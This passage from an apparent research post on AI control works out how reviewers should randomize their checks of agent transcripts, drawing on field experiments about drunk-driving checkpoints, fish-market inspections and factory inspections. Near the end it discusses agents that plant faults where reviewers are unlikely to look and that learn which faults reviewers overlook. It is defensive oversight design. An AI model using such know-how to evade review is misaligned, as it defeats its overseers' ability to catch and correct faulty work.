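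We can prove that no plan does better. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of the eight blocks, every order takes 4.5 checks on average. The fault is in a hinted block a quarter of the time. On average, finding it takes at most $c$ checks in that case and at most $r$ otherwise, so $\tfrac{1}{4}c + \tfrac{3}{4}r$ must be at least 4.5.

To get a result between the two extremes, the reviewer can toss a weighted coin to decide whether the hinted blocks come first or last, and shuffle the blocks within each group. If the hinted blocks come first 80% of the time, the averages are 2.7 and 5.1 checks. The coin toss is optimal here, unlike in the two-check review, because this kind of hint doesn't distinguish between blocks 6 and 7.

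Tossing a coin between full trust and no trust fails when the reviewer can miss faults. Someone who fully trusts the hint would look at blocks 6 and 7 again and again and never open the others, so the average search time for a wrong hint would be infinite. The best plans instead start with a fixed number of rounds on the hinted blocks, and then alternate between the other blocks and the hinted ones. (The reviewer can also randomize between neighbouring numbers of rounds.) If the reviewer notices a fault half the time, the average numbers of checks are:

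| Opening rounds on blocks 6 and 7 | Hint right | Hint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hint ignored | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 19.5 |

Each extra round adds two checks if the hint is wrong, but saves only half as much as the previous round if the hint is right. With the forecast's 60% chance that the hint is right, three rounds are best, though only slightly better than two. One round is probably enough if the agent can influence the hint.

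### Checkpoints, fish markets and factories

Field experiments on people show that a predictable schedule can quickly lose its effect. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues worked with the police in Rajasthan, India, on a campaign against drunk driving in 2010 and 2011. Police chiefs named the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. The researchers randomly assigned some stations to hold every checkpoint at the best place, others to rotate among the three on random days, and others to hold none.

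Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 35%. Fixed ones had no significant effect, and the difference between the two was significant. Deaths at night fell by 36% with rotation, but that estimate is less certain. Drivers evidently learned where the fixed checkpoints were. The more often police used the same spot, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there per night, while the number caught at rotating checkpoints did not decline.

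Banerjee and colleagues also fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to look for a better campaign. With 20 checkpoints to place, the best plan put 8 on the top road and 12 on the other two, a mixed schedule roughly like the one described above. But if drivers had started with correct beliefs about the police strategy, the best plan would have put 90% of the checkpoints on the top road, because the main purpose of a checkpoint would then be to show that the campaign had begun. So spreading the checks isn't always better when people know the policy, at least when the aim is to deter them rather than find an existing fault.

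*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied inspections in Chile during a September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. In a trial covering 106 groups of market sellers, inspectors visited some groups on a regular schedule and others on days that were hard to predict. Undercover shoppers recorded whether they could buy hake. Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls with hake for sale by 19 percentage points. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, which could easily have been chance. The difference between the two schedules was significant ($p = 0.036$).

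More frequent visits didn't work better. The estimated reduction was 7 points with two visits a week and 16 points with one, although the gap could be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that each visit also taught sellers how to get around the inspectors. Some hid the fish behind the stall, and others put fresh fish on ice and said they had caught it before the ban. After four visits, nearly every seller who still had hake was doing one or the other. An agent that gets detailed feedback from every review could similarly learn which kinds of fault reviewers overlook, so a team may need to vary how it checks as well as which blocks it checks.

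Evidence from Indian factories favours targeting. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for a random group of polluting plants and assigned the extra visits at random. (The full sample was 960 plants in Gujarat, according to the research network J-PAL.) The plants complied only slightly more than before. Even though the regulator had poor information about pollution, the visits it chose found more extreme violators than the random visits did, and in simulations its choices led to three times more pollution abatement than the same number of random visits.

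These results are consistent if what matters is whether violators can avoid a check by moving the violation. A drunk driver can take another road and a fish seller can wait for another day, but a polluting factory stays where it is and is likely to be polluting next month too. Honest mistakes are like the factory's pollution, since the agent doesn't move them when the reviewer's plan changes. Planted faults are more like drunk driving, since they can be placed where the reviewer is unlikely to look. The Gujarat study therefore supports keeping $m$ small when most faults are accidental, while the other two support keeping it above zero when some faults may be planted.

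Agent review differs from these experiments in important ways. The drivers and sellers remembered earlier checks and risked losing money or their freedom. An agent with fixed weights and no memory of earlier runs can't learn the schedule of checks from experience, though it could still guess that reviewers look first at the step where the model gets its score. The experiments also measured how much people misbehaved, while a reviewer of a finished transcript wants to know the chance of finding a fault that is already there.

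The field results probably matter most when review outcomes feed back into training, because the agent can then adapt to the schedule over many runs, as the drivers did. A team that keeps its reviews out of training could start with a small minimum, such as 0.05, and raise it before it starts training on them.
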